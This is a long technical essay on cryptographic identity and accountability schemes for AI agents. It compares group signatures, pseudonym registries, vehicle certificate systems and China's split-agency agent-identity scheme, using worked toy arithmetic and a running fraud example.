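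The opener also has to publish the intermediate value, $12^3=3$ for the flat search, with a zero-knowledge proof that the same secret exponent turns 4 into 18 and 12 into 3. Anyone can then do the division and get 9, but the opener's secret stays hidden. The issuer's records contain the woman's signature on the tag 9, made the day she joined. Neither authority knows that her secret key is 8, so neither can sign as her.

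With numbers this small, anyone could find the opener's secret by trying eleven exponents. Real schemes use groups so large that the same search is infeasible, although a future quantum computer could recover the secret.

### Boneh, Boyen and Shacham's short signatures

*Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) presents the best-known practical scheme. One motive for it was a project by carmakers and the US government to have cars broadcast safety warnings to one another. Every message needed a signature under 250 bytes, and drivers didn't want their cars tracked.

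The issuer holds a secret number $\gamma$. A member's key is a pair $(A,x)$ that satisfies

$$A^{\gamma+x}=g_1,$$

where $g_1$ is public. Producing a new valid pair without $\gamma$ is believed to be infeasible, even for members who combine their keys. The value $A$ acts as both certificate and tag.

Verifiers check the certificate using a pairing, an operation on two group elements that lets them test relations between hidden exponents. Pairings are useful here, but in some groups they make plain ElGamal encryption unsafe. In the toy example, dividing $(12,4)$ by $(16,18)$ cancels the tag and leaves $(18,13)$, which is $(4^3,18^3)$. An observer who could tell that both numbers carried the same exponent would know that the two requests came from one member, and a pairing can provide exactly this test. Boneh and colleagues therefore encrypt the tag with two random numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

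$$T_1=u^{\alpha},\qquad T_2=v^{\beta},\qquad T_3=A\,h^{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The opener holds secrets $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ such that $u^{\xi_1}=v^{\xi_2}=h$, and uses them to recover the tag as $A=T_3/(T_1^{\xi_1}T_2^{\xi_2})$. Opening works as in the toy scheme, except that there is one more factor to divide out.

A signature consists of the three encrypted values and six numbers from the proof, for a total of 1,533 bits, or 192 bytes. This size gives security equal to that of 1,024-bit RSA, which is too weak for new systems today. Signing takes eight exponentiations, and verifying takes six exponentiations and one pairing.

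In the basic version, the issuer generates each member's whole key and could sign as any of them. Boneh and colleagues describe an extension that adds a number $y$, chosen by the member and hidden from the issuer, so that the certificate satisfies $A^{\gamma+x}h_1^{\,y}=g_1$. A scheme for agents would need this extension to stop a business that issues keys from framing its customers. The proof of anonymity assumes that the attacker never sees the result of an opening. Boneh and colleagues consider this reasonable because access to the opener will probably be tightly controlled. The assumption would be harder to defend if online shops filed thousands of complaints.

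### Running times today

Chator and colleagues tested public implementations on an Apple laptop with an M1 Pro chip. Boneh, Boyen and Shacham's scheme took 2.26 milliseconds to sign and about 3.2 to verify, whether the group had 32 members or just over a million. A scheme from 2016 took 1.5 milliseconds to sign and 3.4 to verify. An agent that made a thousand presentations a day would spend two or three seconds on signatures, so speed is no longer an obstacle.

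The measured signatures were 2,984 bytes for the 2004 scheme and 1,416 for the newer one, far longer than the original 192 bytes. Larger numbers explain only part of the increase, because nine numbers would take 288 bytes at the 256 bits each that Chator and colleagues assume in their estimates. Most of the rest probably comes from how the research code stores the numbers.

Ring signatures need no manager. A signer adds her public key to a collection of other people's and proves that one key in the collection is hers, and no authority can open the signature. Without a manager's certificates, however, signing for a large group can take much longer and produce a much larger signature. In the same tests, one ring signature scheme took more than three minutes to sign for a ring of about a million keys and produced a 67-megabyte signature.

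Schemes designed to resist quantum computers are catching up. *DGSP* (2026), presented at the Eurocrypt conference, uses only hash functions and conventional encryption. On an older Intel laptop, with the stronger security settings, it signs in about 1.4 milliseconds and opens a signature in 0.7, even with 33 million members. Signatures at those settings take 32,016 or 52,080 bytes, compared with 8,464 at a weaker setting. The drawback for agents is that each signature uses up a certificate that the manager has to make beforehand. With the faster setting, one processor core takes 61 milliseconds to make a certificate, or about a minute to make a thousand. The same manager also handles both issuing and opening, although anyone can check whether it has opened a signature correctly.

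### Sharing or narrowing the power to open

Two parties can share the opener's key so that neither can open a signature alone. In the toy example, one picks the secret share 5 and publishes $4^5$, which leaves 12. The other picks 9 and publishes $4^9$, which leaves 13. Multiplying 12 by 13 gives 156, which leaves 18, the same public key as before. The shares add modulo 11 because the powers of 4 repeat every eleven steps, so the combined secret is 14 − 11 = 3, which neither party ever learns.

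To open $(12,4)$, each party raises 12 to the power of its share. The results are 18 and 4, and their product is 3 modulo 23. Dividing the second number in the pair, 4, by 3 gives the tag 9, as before. The shares stay secret, so both parties have to take part again in the next case.

If every party must consent to an opening, any one of them can block a justified opening by refusing or by losing its key share. Threshold schemes avoid this by requiring only some of the parties, such as any two of three. *Short Threshold Dynamic Group Signatures* divides the issuer's role among several parties as well as the opener's, on the grounds that each is otherwise a single point of failure. Dividing the issuer's role matters as much to a fraud victim as dividing the opener's, since a single corrupt issuer could enrol people who don't exist.

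Sharing the opening key controls who can open a signature but not which signatures they open. In group signatures with message-dependent opening, the opener also needs a key for the specific message from another authority, called the admitter. Ohara, Sakai and colleagues (2013) combined Boneh, Boyen and Shacham's scheme with identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key and an authority can produce the matching private key later. Their scheme removed earlier versions' limit on the number of problematic messages.

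If the shop proves that the order was fraudulent, the admitter releases the key for that order's exact text. The opener can then identify who signed the order, but can't use the key to identify who signed the inquiry to the clinic. If thousands of agents sign the same words, such as "please quote for a new roof", one key lets the opener identify all of them, so each request should include a unique number.

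### Linking requests without naming anyone

A service can detect some misuse only if it can tell that several requests came from the same member. For example, twelve unpaid orders look like unrelated failed sales until the shop knows that one member placed them all. Several kinds of scheme reveal this link without revealing the member's name.

One way is to give each service its own public base number and have the member raise it to the power of her secret key. Suppose the clinic's base is 13 and the letting agency's is 8. The woman's agent uses her secret key, 8, to show the clinic $13^8$, which leaves 2, and the agency $8^8$, which leaves 4. A zero-knowledge proof confirms that the agent used a certified key. These values are pairwise pseudonyms, so the clinic sees 2 every time she returns. The bases in this example are unsafe because $13^2$ leaves 8. Anyone who noticed could square the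 clinic's 2, get the agency's 4 and match her records. Real systems prevent this by computing each base from the service's name with a hash function, so that there is no known relation between the bases.

Traceable signatures use a fresh random base each time, so a member's signatures can't be linked by default. If a member misbehaves, an authority releases a tracing number for her, and anyone who has it can recognise her signatures without opening anyone else's. The tracing number is separate from her signing key, so releasing it doesn't let others sign as her. Other schemes give a linking key to a chosen party, such as a fraud bureau, which can tell whether two signatures share a signer but cannot identify the signer.

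*Unique Group Signatures* (Franklin and Zhang, 2012) describes a scheme in which two signatures by the same member on the same message share a large common part, while signatures on different messages stay unlinkable. A shop could require every agent claiming a new-customer discount to sign the words "new customer, December", and it would detect any agent that claimed twice.

Linking weakens anonymity in two ways. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) points out that opening one linkable signature in effect identifies the signer of every signature linked to it. If the ombudsman opens one of the twelve orders, the shop also learns who made the woman's honest purchases. Linking also lets a thief who has stolen the woman's key, the number 8, compute her pseudonym at the clinic and look for it in leaked records. The full anonymity of the 2003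 model would have prevented this.

### Revoking a member

In Boneh, Boyen and Shacham's scheme, the authority revokes a member by publishing her key. Verifiers use it to compute a new group public key, and each remaining member uses it to update their certificate. The update formula divides by the difference between the member's number $x$ and the revoked member's. This difference is zero for the revoked member, so she cannot update her certificate, and it no longer works.

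If a platform with four million customers revokes 400 cheats, each remaining customer's agent has to process 400 updates, even if it was offline when they were issued. Each entry in the published revocation list also contains a working key. Until a verifier has processed the update, anyone who reads the list can use that key to produce signatures the verifier will accept. Boneh and colleagues therefore warn that updates must reach all verifiers at once, which is difficult to arrange across independent websites.

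With verifier-local revocation, members don't have to update anything. The authority adds a fragment of the revoked member's key to a public list, and verifiers test each new signature against every entry. The fragment isn't enough to sign with. The work grows with the list, so a verifier with 400 revoked members to check runs 400 tests for every request. In simple versions, the entry also matches signatures that the member made before the ban. If the woman were banned for defrauding the shop, her entry would let the clinic and the letting agency identify her earlier inquiries and link them to each other. Some schemes tie each entry to a period of time so that it doesn't match signatures from earlier periods.

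### Large deployments without an opener

The largest deployments of group signatures have no authority that can lift anonymity. They use direct anonymous attestation (DAA), in which a security chip proves to a remote service that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. An earlier design relied on a certification authority that took part in every transaction and could share what it learned with the service. With DAA, the chip gets its credential once and then signs on its own. If a service needs to recognise the chip, for example to reject a machine that makes too many requests, the chip can use a fixed base for that service, which lets the service link its signatures.

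Intel dropped a readable serial number from its processors after protests over privacy, and later developed a variant called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). By 2016 it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys. Chator and colleagues write that an authorised authority can recover the identity of an EPID signer. This appears to be a mistake, since EPID's only parties are an issuer, members and verifiers.

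EPID deals with misuse by revoking signatures. A bad signature contains a base $B$ and the value $K=B^x$, where $x$ is the unknown signer's secret. The issuer puts $(B,K)$ on a list, and every signer must then prove in zero knowledge that raising $B$ to their secret does not give $K$. The guilty member can't prove this, so she is locked out even though nobody knows who she is. In the running example, the shop could have the signature on its fraudulent order added to the list. The woman's agent would then fail at every service that used the list, but the shop would not get its money back.

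These proofs get longer with every entry. Chator and colleagues suggest that this may be why Intel adopted a central server, which receives the signatures, checks them for revocation and passes on the result. It receives far more information than the published design would require. The security proofs were also less reliable than they looked. The first DAA scheme and a later variant meant to be faster both turned out to be insecure and needed fixes.

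DAA and EPID show that anonymous group membership can work on cheap hardware and at very large scale. They are weaker evidence that it would work for agents, because the chips are built to prevent their keys from being copied, whereas an operator can usually copy an agent's key along with the agent. Neither scheme lets an authority open signatures, so they provide no evidence about how opening would work in practice.

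### Enrolling the principal or the agent

A scheme for agents has to settle who joins the group. If the principal is the member, opening a signature identifies someone the shop can sue, and a ban applies to a person who can't easily enrol again. But all her agents then sign with one key, so opening a signature won't show whether her main agent or the sub-agent that compares rents placed the fraudulent orders. Revoking the key also stops the harmless errands, and an attacker who takes over any sub-agent could sign anything in her name.

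Her secret key would probably be stored on the platform's machines, too. Non-frameability protects her from an issuer and an opener who don't know the key, but not from a platform that has it. If the platform is also the issuer, the guarantee gives her very little protection.

Making each agent a member solves some of these problems. An opening then identifies one agent, whose logs investigators can examine, and a ban removes only that agent. But every opening depends on somebody having kept a record of whose agent it was. Agents that exist for a few seconds would need to enrol first, and the revocation list would grow with the number of agents. A cheat could also replace a banned agent with a new one, unless the issuer counted each person's agents. The larger membership doesn't give people more privacy either. If 1,000 customers run 50 agents each, the group has 50,000 members, but an observer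 is still choosing among 1,000 people.

Two recent proposals keep both levels. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would have investigators trace an agent's token through a chain of delegations to a master key, then to an entity it calls an A-corp and the human behind it. This tracing does not require anyone to decide whether an agent is still "the same" one as yesterday. In He and colleagues' system, a person proves their identity once, then links each agent's key in a separate step. Sub-agents on the same server as their parent inherit its link.

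Group signatures could follow the same pattern, which looks like the better choice for consumer agents. The woman would be the enrolled member and keep her main key on her phone. She would certify a short-lived key for each agent, and the agent would prove in zero knowledge that some enrolled member had certified its key. It would also encrypt two tags to the opener, one for her and one for itself, so that an opening would identify both. The proofs would be longer, and her phone would have to be online whenever she started a new agent. But she could withdraw one agent's key without stopping the others, and a platform that held only the agents' keys could misuse them only until they expired.

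## Pseudonyms that a registry can trace and revoke

A registry can hide a principal's name from services and still find her after a fraud, without the special cryptography of group signatures. The agent signs each request with an ordinary key under a meaningless pseudonym. The registry, which is not a party to the transaction, certifies the pseudonym and records who is behind it. A cheated shop can ask the registry for help finding the principal.

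### Many names from one secret

A keyed function takes a secret key and a text and returns a number. The same key and text always give the same number, but without the key nobody can predict the number or tell that two numbers came from one key. If $k$ is the woman's secret and $c$ describes the context in which her agent is acting, her pseudonym is

$$P=F_k(c).$$

The result is a pairwise pseudonym if the context is the verifier's name, and a per-task identity if the context is the task. With a per-task identity, the clinic sees a new number each time she asks about something. But asking three builders for quotes is a single task, so all three would see the same number unless the context also included the builder's name.

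| Who tries to link her actions | Context is the verifier | Context is the task |
|---|---|---|
| One service, across several tasks | Succeeds | Fails |
| Two services, across different tasks | Fails | Fails |
| Two services, within one task | Fails | Succeeds |
| Anyone with $k$ or the registry's records | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If a pseudonym were only a number, an agent could invent one with nobody behind it, so the registry has to certify each one. A service that had seen the number could also reuse it elsewhere, so the agent needs a secret signing key for each pseudonym. Making thousands of key pairs and uploading the public keys would be slow for a small device. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a shortcut called butterfly keys, in which the device sends one public key and a keyed function, and the registry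 derives as many further public keys as it needs.

The toy arithmetic from the group signature example, in which the powers of 4 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, shows how this works. The woman's device keeps the secret 8 and sends the registry 9, the remainder of $4^8$. Suppose the keyed function gives 5 for her first certificate and 2 for her second. The registry computes two public keys:

$$9\cdot 4^5=16,\qquad 9\cdot 4^2=6 \pmod{23}.$$

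Her device adds the same numbers to its secret, modulo 11, and gets the matching private keys, 2 and 10. The registry can't sign with either key because it doesn't know her secret, 8, but it can recognise both public keys as hers. In the design by Brecht and colleagues, a second authority therefore adds a random number to each key and encrypts the resulting certificate so that only the device can read it.

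### The workshop proposal

Hadfield and colleagues describe an agent registry that participants designed at their August 2026 workshop. An agent registers with a third party, which links it to a principal and gives it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Each service can then ignore the identifier, ask the registry only whether it exists, or ask for items from a longer record called the agent profile.

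The profile would list the agent's underlying models, the tests run on them and the company that provides the agent. It would also name the principal and state what the agent may do and who approved it. Optional fields could describe the agent's goals. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts in escrow and release some or all of them through due process of law if the agent caused harm. The group thinks companies could start on this voluntarily, using existing and proposed standards, without a new law or public body.

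In the running example, the clinic might only confirm that the identifier exists, while the shop might also ask about the agent's spending limit. After the fraud, the shop would probably need a court order or something similar to get the woman's name out of escrow.

This proposal hides her name, but her tasks can still be linked. A pairwise identifier stays the same each time she deals with a given service, so the clinic could connect an inquiry about fertility treatment in March with one about depression in October. Hadfield and colleagues also compare the identifier to a licence plate, which looks the same to everyone who sees it. An identifier like that would be worse for her, because the clinic and the letting agency could match their records. Even if the identifiers differed, two services that asked for enough fields from her profile might match her, because few agents in one town are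 likely to share the same provider, spending limit and stated aim.

Because services query the registry whenever an agent arrives, its operator could see which services the woman's agent visits and when. Services could avoid most of these queries by checking signed certificates themselves. The woman could get a fresh identifier for each task by registering a new agent, but the registry could still link all the identifiers.

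*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a less private scheme, in which each agent has a permanent identifier backed by an authoritative record. That might suit a company's purchasing agent, but it would give the woman's agent a lasting name, which per-task identities avoid.

### Identity trusts

Wayne Chang, founder of SpruceID, which builds digital identity systems for governments, spoke at the same workshop. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?*, a post based on the talk, warns that a government agency would see every transaction if it both issued agents' credentials and ran the systems that process them. Chang instead proposes an "identity trust", a regulated intermediary such as a bank or a fiduciary, which would issue the credentials, hold the link between agent and principal, and disclose it only under defined conditions. Banks already handle customer records similarly.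 They produce them in response to lawful requests but don't send them to every shop where a customer pays.

The agent would carry its credentials in a digital wallet and show each service only the proof that service needs, so the trust would not have to take part in every transaction. If there were several trusts, none of them would hold everybody's links, but a service could often see which trust had issued a credential. That would reveal little about the customer if the issuer were a high-street bank, but it would narrow the search considerably if the issuer were a private bank with 600 clients. A bank that also handled the woman's payments could compare when she made them with when it issued her credentials, and work out much of her day.

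Chang does not specify who should qualify as an issuer or how often an agent's pseudonym should change. Identity trusts therefore address who should hold the link, and they could work with either pairwise or per-task names.

### Certificates for cars

Connected cars are the best-developed precedent for giving machines names that change. In the American design, a car broadcasts its position and speed up to ten times a second so that other cars can warn their drivers of a likely collision. Boneh, Boyen and Shacham proposed short group signatures to authenticate these messages without letting anyone track the car. The Security Credential Management System (SCMS), which a consortium of carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation, instead gives each car a large supply of ordinary certificates.

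The work of issuing them falls to several organisations.

1. When a car's equipment first goes into service, it receives a long-term enrolment certificate, which it uses only to deal with the SCMS.
2. The car signs a single request with this certificate and sends it to a registration authority, through a proxy that hides the car's location.
3. The registration authority checks the request, derives the public keys and shuffles the car's certificate requests with those of other cars. The test system does this after collecting 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever comes first.
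4. Two linkage authorities each supply a number for every certificate, encrypted so that only the certificate authority can read it.
5. The certificate authority combines the two numbers, puts the result in the certificate, signs it and encrypts it for the car, without knowing which car that is.
6. The registration authority, which can't read the certificates, bundles them into weekly batches for the car to download.

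Each certificate lasts a week and a car has at least 20 valid at once, so it needs at least 1,040 a year. It can store enough for one to three years. For 300 million vehicles, the total is about 300 billion certificates a year. The largest existing system that Brecht and colleagues knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion a year.

An earlier trial gave each certificate its own five-minute slot, so each car needed 105,120 certificates a year. The average American commutes for less than an hour a day, so more than 95% of them would have gone unused, and storing three years' worth in every car would have cost too much. Under the weekly design, a car may reuse a certificate, which lets receivers link messages signed with the same certificate, but only within that week.

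### Revoking future certificates without exposing past ones

A revocation list that named every certificate of every revoked car would be enormous. The linkage authorities solve this problem with chains of seeds. Each authority picks a random starting seed for the car and produces each week's seed by hashing the previous one. From the seed for week $i$, it derives a number for each certificate $j$ in that week. With $x$ standing for authority 1 or 2, the calculation is roughly

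$$s_x(i)=H\big(s_x(i-1)\big),\qquad p_x(i,j)=F_{s_x(i)}(j),\qquad L(i,j)=p_1(i,j)\oplus p_2(i,j).$$

The certificate contains $L(i,j)$, which combines a binary number from each of two authorities using $\oplus$. This operation gives a 1 wherever the two numbers' digits differ and a 0 elsewhere. If one authority's number is 1011 and the other's is 0110, the certificate contains 1101. An authority that knows only 1011 can't pick out that certificate from everyone else's.

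To revoke a car in week 30, the SCMS publishes both of the car's seeds for that week in a revocation list. Any receiver can then compute the numbers on the car's certificates for week 30 and all later weeks, and reject its messages. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the list does not help anyone link the car's messages from weeks 1 to 29. Each car needs only one entry, and a list of 10,000 revoked cars takes up about 400 kilobytes.

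A misbehaviour authority decides whether to revoke a car. When it receives reports about two suspicious messages signed under different certificates, the certificate authority gives it the encrypted numbers behind both, and one linkage authority tells it only whether they belong to the same car. If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke the car, the certificate authority gives it a fingerprint of the original request, which the misbehaviour authority passes to the registration authority. The registration authority uses this to find the car's enrolment certificate and stops issuing new certificates to it, but doesn't tell the misbehaviour authority which car it is. Finally, the linkage authorities hand over the two seeds.

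This process blocks a car without revealing its owner, so it is a better precedent for revocation than for compensating a victim. Some vehicle designs also support tracing. *SECMACE* (2017) describes a system that keeps a map from short-term to long-term identities for accountability, and *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) includes a resolution authority among the standard roles. An agent registry would need a similar role, because the cheated shop needs the name of the person who enrolled.

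Applying weekly seeds to agents would also create a privacy problem. Suppose the woman's agent runs all four errands on Monday and the registry revokes it on Tuesday. The published seeds cover the whole current week, so anyone with the services' records could link Monday's clinic inquiry to the fraudulent orders and the flat search. If the registry instead published the seeds for the following week, those errands would stay unlinkable, but her certificates would keep working until Sunday. Hourly seeds would reduce both problems but would require a separate set of certificates for every hour.

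The design also depends on keeping the organisations separate. The registration authority and the certificate authority could together work out which certificates belong to which car. The two linkage authorities could do the same, and because they keep the starting seeds, they could link past certificates as well as future ones. Brecht and colleagues therefore require different organisations to run these parts, with the misbehaviour authority separate from all of them. They also recommend limiting how many requests the misbehaviour authority can make and auditing the logs regularly.

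### Deployment so far

The figure of 300 billion certificates a year is for a system at full capacity, which is still a long way off. *C-V2X* (2025), from the trade magazine ITS International, reports that the US communications regulator adopted final rules for vehicle radio in November 2024. The rules let companies and transport agencies deploy the equipment without temporary waivers. USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet* says that the industry has developed a list of approved certificate providers and that a consortium sets security tests for devices.

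Agreement on the rules has come more slowly. *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), by 5GAA, an association that promotes connected cars, found no commonly accepted certificate policy in the United States or Canada. A few providers had written their own policies, but a car with one provider's certificate might reject messages from a car with another's. The European Union has a central policy, and the European Commission publishes the lists of trusted authorities on a website it describes as still in a pilot phase.

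The industry had also not settled what a car must do to lose its certificates. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) reports that systems then being deployed had not specified when to use each remedy, and warns that inconsistent decisions could seem unfair. The question would be harder for an agent registry, because a fraudulent order placed by an agent is harder to recognise than an implausible position reported by a car.

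### How long revocation takes

The simplest way to exclude a car is to stop giving it new certificates, but a car that has already downloaded a three-year supply could keep sending signed messages until they run out. 5GAA notes that detecting misbehaviour and acting on it can take a week, so it may not be worth responding to a fault that lasts less than a day.

Revocation lists work sooner, but every receiver has to download and process them, and 5GAA warns that a list with millions of entries could slow down even the most capable devices. Activation codes revoke a car without making the list longer. The car stores its certificates in locked form and needs a new code for each period, which the operator can withhold from a revoked car. To reinstate the car, the operator only has to send the code, because the car already has the certificates.

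Short-lived certificates would be a still simpler method for agents. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that cars wouldn't need revocation lists if they could fetch new certificates often, but most cars don't connect to the SCMS often enough. Agents are usually online, so a registry could issue certificates that expire after ten minutes and refuse to renew them for any agent that cheats. However, the registry would then have to stay online at all times, and it would see when each agent was active.

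A registry's revocation can also fail to reach the services that rely on the registry. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested the same problem with agents' delegated permissions. They sent a revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways between agents and their tools. Both receivers stored it and confirmed delivery, but a deliberate fault kept one from passing it to its gateways. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls (49.78%) still took effect.

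That percentage follows from giving the faulty receiver half of the gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that confirmed delivery of a revocation is poor evidence that the recipient has stopped accepting the credential. Liu and colleagues would count a revocation as complete only after every gateway had confirmed it and separate checks had found no further effects. An open registry may not be able to meet that standard, because it might not know every shop that accepts its certificates.

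### An agent with a thousand tasks a day

If each task uses one certificate, the yearly totals are as follows.

| User | Certificates per year |
|---|---|
| Car with 20 a week | 1,040 |
| Car with one every five minutes | 105,120 |
| Agent with 4 tasks a day | 1,460 |
| Agent with 1,000 tasks a day | 365,000 |

A car gets 20 certificates a week. The woman's four errands a day would need only slightly more than that, but the busy agent would need about 350 times as many. With a car's allowance, the agent would have to use each certificate for about 350 tasks, and services could link all the tasks that shared a certificate.

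A data centre can easily store 365,000 certificates, so the storage limit that ruled out five-minute slots for cars matters much less here. The load on the issuer is more serious. A platform with four million customers, each with an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day, would need 4 billion certificates a day, or about 46,000 every second. That is 1.46 trillion a year, nearly five times the planned total for all American vehicles. At 100 bytes per certificate, the registry's records would grow by 146 terabytes a year. A large company could afford this, but the records would be extremely sensitive.

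Delays in revocation also matter more for a busy agent. If its tasks are spread evenly over the day, it completes about 7 every ten minutes, 42 an hour and 7,000 a week. A revocation process as slow as the one for cars would let a cheating agent finish thousands of tasks after the first complaint.

Holding many valid certificates also lets one agent pose as many customers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *SECMACE* describes the usual remedy for cars of issuing certificates with non-overlapping lifetimes and keeping the keys in secure hardware. An agent that works on many tasks at once needs overlapping certificates, so this remedy would slow it down. A shop that offers one discount per customer should instead ask for a pairwise pseudonym and rely on the registry to issue only one per person. This pseudonym would also let the defrauded shop block the woman's agent after its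 first unpaid order.

### Compared with group signatures

Registries mostly use simpler cryptography. Services check ordinary signatures, which a registry could replace with signatures that resist quantum computers, although Brecht and colleagues note that butterfly keys would need a redesign. Checking for revoked members can also take less computation. A service with linkage seeds can compute the revoked numbers once a week and look up each request in the results, whereas verifier-local revocation tests every request against every entry. Even for 400 revoked agents that each do 1,000 tasks a day, the week's 2.8 million numbers would take up only about 25 megabytes, at the nine bytes that the SCMS uses for each.

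In exchange, somebody has to issue certificates constantly and store data that links them. A group member can sign any number of requests with one certificate, and the opener needs only a secret key and the membership list. A registry has more linking data and must keep using it to issue new certificates, so the data is harder to lock away. But a registry can delete its records after a year, which makes the pseudonyms in them untraceable even to the registry, whereas an opener's key can unmask old signatures for as long as the key exists.

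A registry is also less able to prove that it has named the right person. An opener has to produce a proof that anyone can check, but a registry just looks up a name in a table, and others have to trust the result. A corrupt registry could make a key itself, certify it and record it under the woman's name. Butterfly keys could help prevent this, although Brecht and colleagues don't propose them for that purpose. The registry could keep the request in which she signed the number 9, and a court could require it to produce the numbers that lead from 9 to the key on the disputed certificate. If the registry had made the key itself, it could not work out those numbers without knowing her secret 8.

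That check protects her from a false accusation but not from a registry that looks her up without good reason. The SCMS deals with this by dividing the records among several organisations, and China's national scheme splits the link across two agencies.

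## China's national scheme: the link split between two agencies

China has built a national system in which no single registry records both an agent and the person behind it. According to He and colleagues, the Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents they use. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the country's economic planning commission, can tell which agents have the same owner without knowing who that owner is. A service that deals with an agent learns only that a verified person or organisation is behind it.

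This description comes from the people who built and operate the system. The lead author founded Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that runs it. The co-authors work for SIC and other state bodies involved. The system is closed, so outsiders can't test their claims. But He and colleagues also list many weaknesses, and these admissions deserve more trust than the benefits they claim, because they had little to gain from making them.

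### Binding an agent to a person

The scheme builds on an identity service that China already offers to internet users. The rules for that service, the Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), took effect in July 2025 and define a "network number" as a string of letters and digits that corresponds to a person's legal identity but contains no readable personal details. The service can confirm to an app that a person is real without sharing her name. If the woman in the running example lived in China, she would link her agent to herself as follows.

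1. She opens SIC's agent-identity app, which redirects her to the ministry's service. The service checks her identity, including her face.
2. The ministry sends SIC a confirmation and a pairwise reference, a lasting number for this woman that it gives to no other organisation.
3. SIC issues her a personal identifier without learning her name.
4. She installs a connector supplied by SIC on her computer, phone or cloud server. Her agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
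5. SIC registers the public key and issues a credential that ties it to her personal identifier. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference.
6. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

She can add more agents later without another face check. A company follows the same process, except that a state register of organisations, rather than the ministry, confirms its identity.

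When a service requires someone to be accountable, the connector creates a new presentation for that request. The presentation proves that the agent has a verified principal without revealing the principal's personal identifier. The service checks the presentation and keeps it as evidence.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference and the woman's legal identity | Her personal identifier and her agents |
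| SIC | The reference, her personal identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her legal identity |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address, public key and network location | The reference and her legal identity |
| Clinic, letting agency, builders and shop | The agent's address and the presentations they keep | The reference, her personal identifier and her legal identity |
| Legal authority after a trace | Both halves of the link for that agent | The links for other agents, unless it asks for them |

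None of the cryptography is new. The privacy comes from dividing the records, with SIC storing the agents and the ministry storing the names. This is safer than a single database because a thief who copied only one set of records could not match agents to names.

He and colleagues assume that each agent runs on equipment its principal controls, but many consumer agents, including Meta's Muse, don't. A platform that hosts the woman's agent would hold the agent's private key, see all four errands and probably know her name from her account. Splitting the link between two agencies would therefore hide very little from the platform.

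### How a trace works

After the fraud, the shop has the presentation that came with each order, but it can't look the woman up itself and has to persuade the police or a court to do so. He and colleagues defend this as deliberate, since any method that let victims identify people on their own would also help businesses profile their customers. But if a small shop's loss is modest, the police might never trace the order.

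If a legal authority takes the case, it first orders SIC to hand over the agent's reference, then takes that reference to the ministry and orders it to supply the matching identity. If the reference is 5831, SIC's records link the agent's key to 5831, and the ministry's records link 5831 to the woman. Only the authority can connect the agent to the woman, because SIC never learns her name and the ministry never learns which agent prompted the request.

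Each agency must have a valid legal order before it answers, but no technical control would stop it from answering an improper one. A state that compels both agencies can identify anyone in the system, and it could match all the records at once if it obtained both sets. He and colleagues concede that threshold opening, in which several parties must use their key shares for each case, would resist abuse better. They kept the institutional split because the ministry's service already worked that way and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding it. They also point out that the state would probably appoint the key-share holders anyway.

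The split looks weaker still when the police do the tracing. He and colleagues include law-enforcement agencies among the authorities that may trace an agent. The Ministry of Public Security, which the China Media Project describes as China's top law enforcement agency, holds the identity half of the link. A police investigator would therefore need only one disclosure from outside the ministry. Internal rules may keep the identity service apart from investigators, but such rules are a much weaker barrier than two independent agencies.

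An authority could also search the records in reverse, starting with the woman's name. It could get her reference from the ministry and ask SIC for every agent attached to it. With the agents' addresses, it could then demand the presentations that services had kept. The authority could therefore use a tool for finding out who cheated a shop to list the services that one person's agents had contacted.

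A person whom a legal authority has traced would probably not find out. Neither agency tells people that they have been traced, and neither knows that it has helped connect a particular person to a particular AI agent. Only the legal authority could notify the person, and He and colleagues note that most states don't require it to.

Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs into a record of a whole trace. He and colleagues argue that combining them would require access to both halves of the link, so stronger auditing would partly undo the privacy. This seems too pessimistic, because if both agencies recorded the number of the legal order, an auditor could check that every identity the ministry disclosed matched an order and a disclosure by SIC, without seeing any names or agents. This would reveal excessive tracing but miss officials who kept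 a trace out of the logs.

He and colleagues also claim that nobody can frame an innocent principal, because the binding step authenticates her and only her agent's key can sign for the agent. These measures protect her from outsiders, but a dishonest SIC could still register a key of its own under her personal identifier unless each link also required a signature from a key that only she held. Group signatures protect their members even from a dishonest issuer.

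### One address at every service

The scheme hides who the person is but does not stop services from linking her tasks. An agent's public address stays the same at every service so that other agents can find it. The clinic, the letting agency, the builders and the shop would all see the same address, and could combine what they know into a record of the woman's day. The record would not include her name at first, but the letting agency will learn it when she signs a lease, and could then link it to her inquiry at the clinic.

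He and colleagues write at one point that an agent has no persistent pseudonym that others could follow across contexts, but later acknowledge that services can match their records by the agent's address, and that an agent which books one household's appointments may reveal the household's identity. The later account is correct, because an address that never changes is a persistent pseudonym. They also criticise the European Union's digital identity wallet because the issuer's signature is the same in every presentation, which could help an issuer track people. An unchanging address could help every service the agent visits do the same.

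The scheme's pairwise pseudonym is used between the ministry and SIC, so it does not stop the clinic and the letting agency from matching their records.

The woman could get a new address for each errand by linking a new agent each time. Services don't see her personal identifier, so they would have no obvious way to connect the new agents. Four links a day might be tolerable, but 1,000 tasks a day would require 1,000 links, and at ten seconds each she would spend nearly three hours approving them. Software could approve them for her, but He and colleagues want linking to be a deliberate act because that is when a person accepts responsibility for an agent.

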